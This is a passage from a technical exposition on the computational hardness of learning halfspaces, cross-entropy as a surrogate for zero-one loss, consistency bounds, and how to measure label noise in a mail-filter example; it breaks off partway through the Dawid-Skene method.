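Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra proved in 2006 that the problem is NP-hard even when a poor answer is acceptable. For any ε and δ above zero, if some halfspace classifies a fraction 1 − ε of the labelled examples correctly, it is NP-hard to find one that is right on a fraction 1/2 + δ. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Halfspaces and Neural Networks with Random Initialization*, restate this in terms of zero-one loss. Even when the best loss is at most ε, finding a halfspace with a loss of at most 1/2 − ε is NP-hard. For example, when some halfspace is right on 99 percent of the labels, it is NP-hard to find one that is right on even 51 percent, although always giving the more common label is right on at least 50 percent.

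*Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2009) strengthened the result. A monomial is a rule that joins conditions with "and", such as "has a link, and asks for a password, and does not come from a known sender". The paper's first theorem covers examples described by yes-or-no features. For any constant ε above zero, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that correctly labels a fraction 1/2 + ε of the examples, even when a monomial correctly labels a fraction 1 − ε. Every monomial is also a halfspace, so the problem remains hard even when a very simple halfspace explains almost all the labels.

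The proof starts from Label Cover, an NP-hard problem of assigning labels to the points of a network so that as many connections as possible are consistent. Feldman and colleagues turn this problem into a training set. A good solution to the problem gives a simple rule that is right on nearly every example, and any halfspace that beats guessing by ε can be converted into a partial solution. An algorithm that learned such a halfspace quickly would therefore solve the problem quickly too. They match the first four moments (the average, the spread and two further measures of shape) of the distributions behind the positive and negative examples, so that a halfspace that spreads its weight thinly over many features cannot separate them.

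These results closed a wide gap. According to Feldman and colleagues, the best earlier hardness result for halfspaces only ruled out getting within a factor of 84/85 of the best possible agreement, so a fast method that always reached 98 percent of the optimum was still conceivable.

### Learners that can use any classifier

The theorems above concern a learner that must return a halfspace, but a neural network is not limited to halfspaces. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (Bhattacharyya, Ghoshal and Saket, 2017) allows curved boundaries given by a polynomial of any fixed degree and shows that the problem remains NP-hard.

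In *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, Daniely (2016) removed the restriction completely by letting the learner return any classifier that a computer can evaluate quickly. He concludes that for every η and c above zero, even if the best halfspace has an error of at most η, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an error of at most 1/2 − 1/n^c, which for large n is hardly better than tossing a coin.

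Daniely's conclusion depends on an assumption about K-XOR formulas. A K-XOR formula is a long list of constraints, each requiring the number of true statements among K given ones to be odd or to be even. For a random list, even the best assignment of true and false satisfies only about half the constraints. Daniely assumes that no efficient algorithm can distinguish random lists from lists in which some assignment satisfies nearly all the constraints. If an assignment satisfies every constraint, ordinary elimination of variables finds it quickly. The difficulty begins when even the best assignment fails a few constraints, much as it does for halfspaces when even the best halfspace gets a few labels wrong.

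This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP. The usual proof needs the learner to return a halfspace, because the prover can convert a halfspace back into a solution of the puzzle but can't do the same with an arbitrary classifier. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite work suggesting that a proof from standard assumptions would require a major advance in complexity theory. Relying on a stronger assumption carries some risk, and Daniely reports that other researchers refuted an earlier, more speculative assumption of his about a year after he proposed it. Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, gave the result better support by deriving hardness from problems that cryptographers have studied for decades, such as finding approximately the shortest vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions.

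### How the wrong labels are distributed

In all these theorems, the disagreeing labels can fall in the worst possible places. The results change if the errors follow a milder pattern. The table compares three patterns for data with many features and no assumption about how the inputs are distributed.

| How labels go wrong | Error of the best halfspace | Error that a polynomial-time method can guarantee |
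|---|---|---|
| Every label flips with probability 0.1 | 10% | Just above 10% |
| 2% of messages have labels that flip with probability 0.1; the rest are right | 0.2% | Just above 10% |
| An adversary chooses which 1% of labels to flip | 1% | Hardly better than guessing |

The first row is uniform noise, in which every label has the same chance of being wrong. Blum, Frieze, Kannan and Vempala gave a polynomial-time algorithm for it in the 1990s. A method can allow for uniform flips because their average effect on each label is the same everywhere.

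The second row is an example of Massart noise, in which the chance of a flip may vary between messages in an unknown way but never exceeds a cap η below one half. This is closer to what annotators do, since they rarely mislabel an obvious advertisement but often miss a well-written fraud. For decades, no known fast method had a useful guarantee under this noise. Even with a cap of 1 percent and rules that only join conditions with "or", nobody knew whether a fast learner could get its error down to 49 percent.

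Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, found the first such method. It begins with a convex loss that charges for misclassified examples in proportion to their distance from the boundary and gives a smaller credit for correct ones. The average penalty on an example is

(chance of error − λ) × (distance from the boundary)

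where λ is close to the cap η. Minimising this does not give a good classifier for all the data. But there is always a substantial group of examples, far enough from the boundary, on which the error is at most slightly above η. The algorithm keeps its answers for that group, sets the group aside and repeats the procedure on the rest. The result is a list of halfspaces, each used in its own region, with a total error just above η.

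The three researchers also proved that no convex loss, minimised once over all the data, can guarantee even a small improvement on guessing under Massart noise. Their own guarantee concerns error measured against the recorded labels, and the error against the intended labels could reach about twice the cap.

An error near 10 percent is disappointing if the best halfspace has an error of 0.2 percent, but probably no efficient algorithm can guarantee a much lower one. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, showed that if the Learning with Errors problem is hard, no polynomial-time learner can get an error below a constant fraction of η, even when the best possible error is tiny. Learning with Errors requires an algorithm to distinguish linear equations with small random errors from pure noise, and modern cryptography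 relies on its difficulty.

More recent work looks for conditions that make learning easier, such as a margin, which means that no example lies too close to the boundary. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) studies exactly what resources learning requires under this condition. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025) has the subtitle "Massart is No Harder than Random". That comparison applies to reaching an error near η, which is the lowest possible error under uniform noise but can be far from the lowest under Massart noise.

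Another condition is that the inputs have a known distribution. Kalai, Klivans and colleagues (2005), in *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces*, showed that a learner can then cope with arbitrary label errors. For uniformly distributed inputs, their algorithm achieves an error within any fixed ε of the best halfspace's in polynomial time. However, the running time grows quickly as ε shrinks. For Gaussian inputs with d features, Tiegel proved that it must be at least d raised to a power of nearly 1/ε², so halving ε roughly quadruples the exponent. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) extends this kind of lower bound to boundaries that pass through the origin, again assuming that Learning with Errors is hard.

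A developer who relies on such a condition needs to know whether it holds. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) studies algorithms that first test the data and, whenever the data pass, return a classifier with a guarantee on its error.

### What the hardness does not show

An NP-hardness theorem concerns the worst data sets that anyone could construct, such as those built from Label Cover puzzles, and mail archives aren't built that way. The theorems explain why no fast method comes with a guarantee for all data, but we can't use them to predict how well a method will do on a particular archive.

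Cross-entropy can also be hard to minimise when the model is a neural network. Suppose training brings the average cross-entropy on n two-class examples below (ln 2)/n. Then each example has a cross-entropy below ln 2, so the network gives every recorded label a probability above one half and makes no errors. Conversely, if some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly, scaling up the network's final scores drives the cross-entropy towards zero. A method that always minimised cross-entropy would therefore determine whether a network can fit every label.

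Minimising zero-one loss is hard for many networks. Zhang and colleagues cite a 1992 proof by Blum and Rivest that training a network with one hidden layer is NP-hard. *Deep-ICE* (He, Miao and Little, 2025) reports that minimising squared loss is also NP-hard for two-layer networks with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs), even if some network fits the data perfectly.

Developers still train such networks successfully. Their practical obstacle to using zero-one loss is that it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The hardness theorems matter to them mainly as a reason not to expect a replacement that always works.

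### Exact search with few features

With few enough features, a computer can find the halfspace with the fewest errors by trying a finite list of candidates. With two features, the data are points on a page and the boundary is a line. The line can slide until it touches one point and then turn until it touches another, without passing over any point, so the computer only needs to try the lines through pairs of points. He and Little proved that, with N points and D features, the best boundary through D of the points makes as few errors as any other, provided the points have no special alignment. The points on the boundary count as correct because a slight tilt can put each of them on its proper side.

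With N points and D features, the number of candidates is N! / (D! × (N − D)!). For 100 points, there are 161,700 candidates with 3 features and about 5 × 10^20 with 20. At a billion candidates per second, the search with 20 features would take about 17,000 years.

He and Little's algorithm, ICE, starts from the boundary that a support vector machine finds and works through the candidates. Each evaluation gives the error count for both ways of assigning the classes to the two sides. If a plane through 3 of 100 points makes 20 errors, the same plane with its sides swapped makes 100 − 20 − 3 = 77. The total running time grows roughly as N^(D+1). He and Little compared ICE with a support vector machine and with logistic regression, which trains a halfspace with cross-entropy. The table gives accuracy on the training data.

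| Examples | Features | Candidate boundaries | ICE | Support vector machine | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 704 | 2 | 0.25 million | 97.30% | 96.88% | 96.59% |
| 283 | 3 | 3.7 million | 77.03% | 72.08% | 73.14% |
| 975 | 3 | 154 million | 94.46% | 94.05% | 94.05% |
| 502 | 4 | 2.6 billion | 78.69% | 74.50% | 75.50% |
| 72 | 5 | 14 million | 80.6% | 77.2% | 73.6% |
| 89 | 6 | 581 million | 95.51% | 91.10% | 89.89% |

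The gain over logistic regression ranges from 0.4 to 7 percentage points, so using the more convenient logistic loss can noticeably reduce accuracy. ICE also did better on held-out data in most cases. He and Little take this as evidence that exact minimisation need not overfit. That is plausible for halfspaces with two to six features, but the results provide little evidence about larger models.

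For 150 points and 3 features, the worst-case time was 1.2 seconds. He and Little extrapolate that an earlier exact method would take about 317 years on the same task.

*Deep-ICE* extends the search to two-layer networks. With K hidden units the time grows as N^(DK+1), because the algorithm must combine K boundaries. The 161,700 planes above already form 13 billion pairs. He and colleagues solved a problem with about 122 billion configurations in minutes on graphics processors, but for larger data sets they first use a heuristic to shrink the data. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) gives an exact method for convex losses, and its time also grows as the number of examples raised to the number of features times the number of hidden units. None of these methods is feasible for a mail filter with thousands of features.

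### A smooth version of zero-one loss

Replacing the jump in zero-one loss with a smooth curve gives gradient descent a slope. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Sridharan (2010), in *Learning Kernel-Based Halfspaces with the Zero-One Loss*, used the S-shaped curve

1 / (1 + exp(−4 × L × score))

where L sets how steep it is. They interpret its value as the probability that the classifier answers "fraud". The loss on each example is then the expected zero-one loss, 1 − p_y.

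Smoothing the loss removes the flatness, but the loss is still not convex, so the search remains difficult. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed, under an assumption about lattices, that no algorithm can learn such classifiers in time polynomial in L. Zhang and colleagues found a method with random restarts whose running time is polynomial in the number of examples and features, but exponential in a quantity that grows with L. The search is therefore manageable when the curve is gentle (small L) and becomes harder as the curve approaches the original jump.

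Even the slope can be too weak to use. The gradient of ln p_y is the gradient of p_y divided by p_y, so

gradient of (1 − p_y) = p_y × gradient of (−ln p_y)

The gradient of the expected zero-one loss is p_y times the gradient of cross-entropy. For the fraudulent message in the first worked example, with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the cross-entropy slopes were (0.5, 0.3, −0.8). Multiplying by 0.2 gives (0.10, 0.06, −0.16). One step of size 1 raises the fraud probability from 0.2 to only 0.242, compared with 0.459 for the same step size on cross-entropy.

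This gets worse the lower p_y is. The next table is for a single message with two possible classes, where the parameters are the two classes' scores. It gives the initial slope for the recorded class's score and the number of steps of size 0.1 that gradient descent needs to raise p_y to 0.5.

| Starting p_y | Slope, cross-entropy | Slope, 1 − p_y | Steps, cross-entropy | Steps, 1 − p_y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
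| 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.16 | 11 | 33 |
| 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.0099 | 28 | about 540 |
| 0.0001 | −0.9999 | −0.0001 | 51 | about 50,000 |

Under the expected zero-one loss, the messages that the filter gets most badly wrong have almost no influence on training. This is useful if their labels are wrong, but it stalls learning if the labels are right. Learning stalls in the same way when a language model is rewarded only for correct answers. An untrained network with 100 classes gives the recorded label a probability of about 0.01, so it learns slowly at first on nearly every example. Making the steps a hundred times larger would compensate for this, but it would also cause very large jumps in the scores of any message near p_y = 0.5, where the slope is already −0.25.

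## Cross-entropy as the trainable substitute

Cross-entropy has a steep slope where the expected zero-one loss is almost flat, which is the main practical reason for training with it. Statisticians derive the same formula by looking for the model that makes the recorded labels most probable.

### Derivation from maximum likelihood

Take again the ten training messages with five ordinary labels, three advertising and two fraud, and assume they are independent of one another. If the filter gives each message the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the probability it assigns to the whole set of labels is

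0.5^5 × 0.3^3 × 0.2^2 = 0.0000338

Statisticians call this number the likelihood. A filter that outputs (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) every time has a likelihood of 0.0000033, about ten times lower. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the parameters that give the highest likelihood.

A product of thousands of probabilities is too small for a computer to store accurately. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum and leaves the ranking of the models unchanged. Reversing the sign and dividing by the number of examples n then gives

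−(1/n) × ln(likelihood) = (1/n) × (sum of −ln p_y over the n examples)

The right-hand side is the average cross-entropy, so the model with the highest likelihood is also the one with the lowest cross-entropy.

For a group of messages with true probabilities q, the average cross-entropy of a report p splits into two parts:

−sum of q_k × ln p_k = (−sum of q_k × ln q_k) + (sum of q_k × ln(q_k / p_k))

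The first part is the entropy of q, and the second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same gap that made cross-entropy a proper loss. For the filter that reports (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the average loss of 1.263 is the sum of an entropy of 1.030 and a divergence of 0.233. Training can reduce only the divergence, because the entropy depends on the data alone.

This makes a raw cross-entropy value hard to judge. A value of 1.03 is the best possible on these messages, but it would be very poor on messages whose class is obvious. Wrong labels also raise the minimum. If two classes are perfectly distinguishable but annotators flip 10 percent of the labels at random, the lowest achievable cross-entropy rises from 0 to 0.325.

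### The gradient

Substituting the softmax formula for p_y gives

−ln p_y = −z_y + ln(exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_K))

where K is the number of classes. The slope of the logarithm for the score z_k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of the exponentials, which is p_k. The term −z_y adds −1 to the slope for the recorded class. So

slope for z_k = p_k − y_k

where y_k is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. The list of the y_k is the one-hot label. For a message recorded as fraud it is (0, 0, 1), and subtracting it from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gives the (0.5, 0.3, −0.8) of the hand-worked step.

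The logarithm in the loss cancels the exponential in the softmax, so the slope approaches −1 as p_y approaches 0. It never goes beyond −1, which limits how far one example can push its own score in a step, and it shrinks toward 0 as p_y approaches 1. With two classes, squared loss on softmax probabilities instead has a slope of −4 × p_y × (1 − p_y)² for the recorded class, which is only −0.0004 at p_y = 0.0001.

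Training settles where the slopes, added up over the ten messages, total zero. For the "ordinary" score the total is 10 × p_1 − 5, which is zero when p_1 is 0.5, the share of ordinary labels. Cross-entropy is also convex in the scores. In a linear classifier the scores are weighted sums of the features, so the loss is convex in the weights too, and gradient descent with small enough steps approaches the lowest value. A deeper network has no such guarantee, because its scores are not linear in its weights.

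In a linear classifier, the slope of the loss with respect to a weight is (p_k − y_k) multiplied by the feature. A message with an unusually large feature value can therefore change the weight much more than an ordinary message can.

### How low cross-entropy limits the error rate

Cross-entropy measured in bits (using base-2 logarithms) is never below zero-one loss. When the filter picks the wrong class, it gives that class at least as much probability as the recorded one, so p_y is at most one half and −log2 p_y is at least 1. When the filter is right, zero-one loss is 0 and cross-entropy cannot be negative. An average cross-entropy of 0.1 bits, or 0.069 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), therefore means the error rate is at most 10 percent.

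The guarantee is weak when the labels are hard to predict. If every message has a 20 percent chance of being fraud, the best filter has an error rate of 20 percent and a cross-entropy of 0.72 bits, so the bound guarantees only that its error rate is at most 72 percent. A better comparison subtracts the unavoidable part of each loss. The excess error is the error rate minus that of the Bayes classifier, and the excess log loss is the cross-entropy minus the entropy.

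Tong Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, proved a bound for two classes that gives, with the excess log loss in nats,

excess error ≤ √(2 × excess log loss)

An excess log loss of 0.02 allows an excess error of up to √0.04 = 0.2. Reducing that limit to 0.02 requires an excess log loss of 0.0002, a hundred times smaller.

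The proof starts with one group of identical messages with a true fraud probability η. If the filter picks the less likely class, its excess error on the group is |2η − 1|. To do so, it must report a probability on the wrong side of one half, and one half itself has the lowest log loss of any report on that side. Zhang showed that reporting one half has an excess log loss of at least 2 × (η − 0.5)², which is half the square of |2η − 1|. So the bound holds within each group, and it also holds for the whole population because the square of an average is never greater than the average of the squares.

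The worst case can occur. Suppose every message has a fraud probability of 0.6 and the filter assigns 0.499 to all of them. Its excess log loss is only about 0.02, but it labels every message "not fraud", so its error rate is 60 percent when 40 percent was possible.

Much of the looseness in the bound comes from messages whose true probability is near one half. If every true probability is either above 0.9 or below 0.1, a wrong choice adds at least 0.368 to the log loss of its group, and the excess error is at most 2.17 times the excess log loss. An excess log loss of 0.02 then limits the excess error to 0.043. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, proved a general version of this improvement for data in which few cases have probabilities near one half.

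They also worked out the tightest bound of this kind for any surrogate and a simple test for which convex losses have one. The test treats the loss as a function of the margin, which is the score multiplied by a label of +1 or −1. A convex loss passes if it has a definite, negative slope at a margin of zero, as cross-entropy does. Their example of a loss that fails is exp(−2 × margin) for negative margins and exp(−margin) for positive ones. It is convex and always decreasing, but it has a kink at zero. For any true probability between one third and two thirds, the score with the lowest average loss is zero, so even a perfectly trained classifier would not favor either class.

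All these bounds measure excess loss relative to the best possible predictor. If the model cannot represent that predictor, some excess log loss remains however long training lasts. Zhang's bound adds this unavoidable excess to the part that better training could remove, then takes the square root of the total.

### Ten points that mislead cross-entropy

A very small data set shows how much harm a restricted model can do. The classifier has one weight w, computes the score w × x and predicts +1 if the score is positive. Nine points lie at x = 1 with the label +1, and one lies at x = 20 with the label −1.

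Any positive w gets the nine points right and the last one wrong. Any negative w does the reverse. Zero-one loss therefore favours a positive w. The average log loss is

(1/10) × (9 × ln(1 + exp(−w)) + ln(1 + exp(20 × w)))

| w | Probability of +1 at x = 1 | Probability of +1 at x = 20 | Average log loss | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | almost 1 | 2.28 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 1 |
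| −0.06 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 9 |
| −1 | 0.27 | almost 0 | 1.18 | 9 |

The log loss is lowest near w = −0.06, where the classifier gets nine of the ten points wrong. This happens because at w = 0 the model gives every point a probability of one half, so the nine points together push w up with a gradient of 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, while the distant point pushes it down with a gradient of 20 × 0.5 = 10.

Other convex losses also give w the wrong sign. Squared loss has its minimum at w = −0.027, and the hinge loss of support vector machines has its minimum at −0.05. The expected zero-one loss is lowest for a large positive w, but gradient descent starting from w = 0 moves in the wrong direction and stops near −0.1.

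A single wrong label could produce this data. If the intended label at x = 20 is +1, a positive w classifies all ten points correctly, and training on the intended labels would produce such a w. With that label flipped, the trained classifier outputs −1 for all ten points, so it gets every intended label wrong.

The log-loss solution changes sign once the odd point's x exceeds 9, so capping the feature at 5 would keep w positive. Alternatively, adding a constant to the score lets the classifier reproduce all ten recorded labels, for example with the score 10 − x. That is the right repair if the label at x = 20 is correct, but if the label is wrong, the more flexible model has fitted the error.

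### Bounds for restricted models

Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong introduced a type of guarantee in 2022 that takes the restriction into account. H stands for the hypothesis set, the collection of all classifiers that the chosen model can represent. An H-consistency bound compares a trained classifier with the best one in H, which may be far from the best of any kind. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, gave the first such bound for cross-entropy, with any number of classes:

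error − best error in H ≤ Γ(cross-entropy − best cross-entropy in H + M) − M_01

Here Γ(t) is an increasing function that never exceeds √(2t). The minimizability gap, M, is the lowest average cross-entropy that any one classifier in H achieves on the whole population, minus the lowest average possible if a different member of H could handle each input. M_01 is the same quantity for zero-one loss.

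For the ten points, the best single w has a log loss of 0.678. If w could be different for each x, a large positive value at x = 1 and a large negative one at x = 20 would bring the loss as close to zero as we like. So M is 0.678, and M_01 is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1. The trained classifier has the lowest cross-entropy in H, which leaves

error − 0.1 ≤ Γ(0.678) − 0.1

Γ(0.678) is about 0.996, so the bound allows an error rate of up to 99.6 percent. The actual rate is 90 percent, so the bound is correct, but it doesn't help in choosing w.

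The older theory gives the same 99.6 percent. Mao and colleagues assume that the model can assign any scores to any single input. Under that assumption, M equals the whole excess log loss that Zhang attributes to the model's limits, so their theorem mainly extends the earlier bounds to many classes.

The minimizability gap can be more informative when a model's scores are bounded. Suppose a two-class network can only produce scores between −1 and 1, and every message has an obvious class. The lowest cross-entropy it can reach on any message is ln(1 + exp(−2)), or 0.127. A network that reaches this value on every message makes no mistakes. Under Zhang's bound, the 0.127 is excess loss, so the error rate could be as high as about 50 percent, but the minimizability gap is zero.

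Mao and colleagues also compared a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. They trained a 34-layer network three times with each loss on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and measured its accuracy.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum-exponential | 87.37% | 57.87% |
| Between sum-exponential and cross-entropy | 90.28% | 65.52% |
| Cross-entropy | 92.59% | 70.93% |
| Between cross-entropy and expected zero-one loss | 92.03% | 69.87% |
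| Expected zero-one loss | 90.35% | 8.99% |

The bound for the expected zero-one loss is linear, which is better than a square root for small excesses, but it is multiplied by the number of classes. Mao and colleagues attribute the poor result on CIFAR-100 partly to this factor and partly to difficult optimisation. The second explanation seems stronger. A loose bound weakens the guarantee on a classifier's performance but does not make the classifier perform badly. With 100 classes, however, the expected zero-one loss gives an untrained network very little gradient.

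Later work examines whether the square root can be avoided. According to *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024), smooth surrogates share this rate when the excess is small. *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) sharpens the bounds with a factor that depends on the classifier. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) combines such bounds with the error due to a finite training set. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) proposes smooth losses with linear rates, so that halving the excess surrogate loss would halve the permitted excess error. A linear rate would reduce the excess error that imperfect training permits, but the minimizability gap would remain for a model as restricted as the one above.

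### Signs of a mismatch during training

A developer can often see zero-one loss and cross-entropy diverge on validation data, which are examples kept out of training. Suppose a two-class filter classifies 90 of 100 validation messages correctly both early and late in training, so its zero-one loss stays the same. Early on, it gives the recorded label a probability of 0.9 on those 90 messages and 0.3 on the other ten. Later, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, and the average cross-entropy is higher because of the ten errors.

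| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence in the answer | Validation cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90% | 0.88 | 0.215 |
| Late | 90% | 0.99 | 0.470 |

The validation cross-entropy has more than doubled, although the filter makes no new mistakes. Training tends to have this effect because larger scores still reduce the training loss after a network classifies its training examples correctly. An operator who only needs the most probable class can ignore the increase and choose between training stages by error rate. The increase does matter to an operator who applies a threshold of 0.01, because the late filter assigns 99 percent probability to answers that are right 90 percent of the time.

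If the late filter is overconfident in this uniform way, the developer can easily correct it by dividing all its scores by about 2.1. This turns its confidence of 0.99 into 0.90 and lowers the cross-entropy to 0.325, without changing the most probable class for any message. The developer should choose the divisor on validation data, because choosing it on the training data would favour large scores. Reading the messages with the highest loss is also useful, since some of them may have wrong labels.

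The ten-point classifier shows a different problem. Its log loss of 0.678 is slightly better than the 0.693 of a coin toss, but it makes nine errors, while always answering +1 would make only one. This is obvious from comparing its error rate with that of always predicting the most common class, but not from the loss alone.

Zhang describes a similar failure with a biased coin that lands heads 99.9 percent of the time. One model gives heads a probability of 1 and another gives it 0.1. The first is wrong about once in a thousand tosses, and the second predicts tails and is almost always wrong. Given enough tosses, squared loss selects the first model, but maximum likelihood selects the second because a single tail gives the first an infinite log loss.

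### Squared loss as an alternative

Squared loss has a guarantee of the same form. If the labels are +1 and −1 and the model's output is a real number, Zhang's theorem limits the excess error to the square root of the excess squared loss. The theory therefore gives little reason to prefer cross-entropy, and the choice depends on experiments.

Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, ran the broadest comparison of its time. It covered 28 tasks in language, speech and vision, with results averaged over five random starts. Squared loss was at least as accurate in 22 of them. These are some of the accuracies:

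| Task | Network | Squared loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising paraphrases in news | LSTM with convolutions | 73.2% | 69.4% |
| Matching questions to answers | BERT | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| Predicting Wikipedia text | Transformer-XL | 76.7% | 77.5% |
| ImageNet photographs | ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet photographs | EfficientNet | 74.6% | 77.0% |

On one speech task, squared loss also reduced the character error rate from 10.7 to 9.7 percent. But the count of 22 includes ties and gains of 0.1 points, which are smaller than the variation between random starts. The results are better evidence that the two losses usually perform similarly than that squared loss is superior.

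Hui and Belkin kept most of the settings that other researchers had tuned for cross-entropy, which put squared loss at a disadvantage. But they raised the learning rate for it and removed the softmax, which seemed to hinder optimisation. With 42 or more classes, they usually rescaled the loss as well. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, they changed the target for the correct class from 1 to 30 and multiplied its error term by 15. A language model has tens of thousands of classes, one for each possible next token, so these results are weak evidence of how well squared loss would work there.

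Without a softmax, the network's outputs can be negative or exceed 1. Hui and Belkin reply, citing other researchers, that softmax outputs are often unreliable as probabilities too. They left calibration out of their own comparison. An operator who only needs the most probable class could reasonably try both losses and keep the one with fewer validation errors. If she needs a threshold of 0.01, she would first have to convert the squared-loss outputs into probabilities and check their calibration.

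## Finding out how many labels are wrong, and in what way

An operator who compares two losses by validation error is counting disagreements with the recorded labels. If 8 percent of those labels are wrong, a filter that always gives the intended answer has a measured accuracy of only 92 percent. To interpret that figure, she needs to know how many labels are wrong and whether the labeling errors follow a pattern.

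### Uniform, class-conditional and instance-dependent noise

A transition matrix, T, describes the pattern of labelling errors. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that annotators record a message of intended class i as class j, so every row adds up to one. The table gives one matrix for each kind of noise. Each cell lists the probabilities of the recorded labels "ordinary", "advertising" and "fraud", in that order.

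| Intended label | Uniform noise | Class-conditional noise | Instance-dependent noise (one well-written message) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Advertising | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.94, 0.01 | 0.08, 0.91, 0.01 |
| Fraud | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.34, 0.04, 0.62 | 0.66, 0.06, 0.28 |

Under uniform noise, described earlier, every label has the same chance ε of being wrong (here 0.1). With more than two classes, all the wrong classes are also equally likely. Under class-conditional noise, the chance of a wrong label depends only on the intended class. In the example, annotators mislabel 38 percent of frauds but only 4 percent of ordinary messages. Under instance-dependent noise, the chance also depends on the message, so every message x has its own matrix T(x). Massart noise, which appeared in the hardness theorems, is instance-dependent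 noise with a cap on the chance of a flip.

A class-conditional matrix can be right on average but wrong for every message. Suppose half of all frauds are well written, with row (0.66, 0.06, 0.28), and the other half are crude, with row (0.02, 0.02, 0.96). The average is (0.34, 0.04, 0.62), which describes neither half. Most researchers assume class-conditional noise anyway, because it leaves only one matrix to estimate. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) says the assumption has worked in practice even where the noise may vary between examples.

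### Slips, ambiguous cases and unclear instructions

Annotators disagree for several reasons, and not every disagreement is noise. If a tired annotator clicks the wrong button, the label is noise because the designer would not endorse it and the annotator would usually correct it on a second look.

Other messages are ambiguous. If a shop sends a receipt with a discount voucher at the bottom, the designer might accept either "ordinary" or "advertising". Neither label is then wrong, so disagreement between annotators is not noise. But recording a single class loses information, and the designer could instead store the share of annotators who chose each class.

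Unclear instructions cause a different problem. Suppose they define fraud as an attempt to obtain money by deception, but the designer also meant to include messages that steal passwords. Careful annotators will label password theft as "ordinary". These labels are noise because they don't match what the designer meant, even though the annotators may all agree. High agreement therefore doesn't rule out this kind of error, and the designer has to read some of the labelled messages herself.

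*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) gives an example from BIRD, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a question into a database query. One question concerns enrolment in grades 1 through 12, but a note attached to it equates those grades with "K-12", which includes kindergarten, so the recorded query counts the wrong pupils. Anyone who trusted the note would make the same mistake.

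### Relabelling a random sample

The most direct way to measure noise is to draw a random sample, ask experts to label it without seeing the recorded labels, and count the differences. Suppose the experts relabel 500 messages and find 40 errors. The estimated error rate is 40/500, or 8 percent, and its standard error is

√(0.08 × 0.92 / 500) = 0.012

Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95 percent interval of 5.6 to 10.4 percent. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small proportions, runs from 5.9 to 10.7 percent. Halving the interval's width would take roughly four times as many messages.

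The operator learns more if she sorts the 500 messages by both labels.

| Intended label | Recorded ordinary | Recorded advertising | Recorded fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 288 | 10 | 2 | 300 |
| Advertising | 8 | 141 | 1 | 150 |
| Fraud | 17 | 2 | 31 | 50 |

Dividing each row by its total gives the class-conditional matrix above. The overall error rate is 8 percent, but annotators mislabelled 19 of the 50 frauds, or 38 percent. With so few frauds, the interval for that rate is wide, from about 26 to 52 percent. An auditor who opened only the messages recorded as fraud would find 3 errors in 34 and miss the 19 frauds recorded as something else.

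The method assumes that the sample is random and that the experts are right. Suppose the experts reject 90 percent of the wrong labels but also 2 percent of the correct ones. If the true error rate is r, they reject a share of 0.9 × r + 0.02 × (1 − r) of all labels. If that share is 0.08, then r = 0.068, so more than a tenth of the apparent noise comes from the experts' mistakes. Expert labels can be quite uncertain. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), experts reviewed pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They initially agreed on only 77 percent of the pictures and had to discuss the rest.

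### Collecting several labels per item

If experts cost too much, several ordinary annotators can label the same messages. A majority vote gives careless annotators as much weight as careful ones. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the true answers, and applied the method to patient records.

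In their model, each message has a hidden intended class, and each annotator has a personal transition matrix. The calculation alternates between guessing the classes and estimating the matrices:

1. For each message, take the share of votes for each class as a first guess at the probabilities of the intended label.
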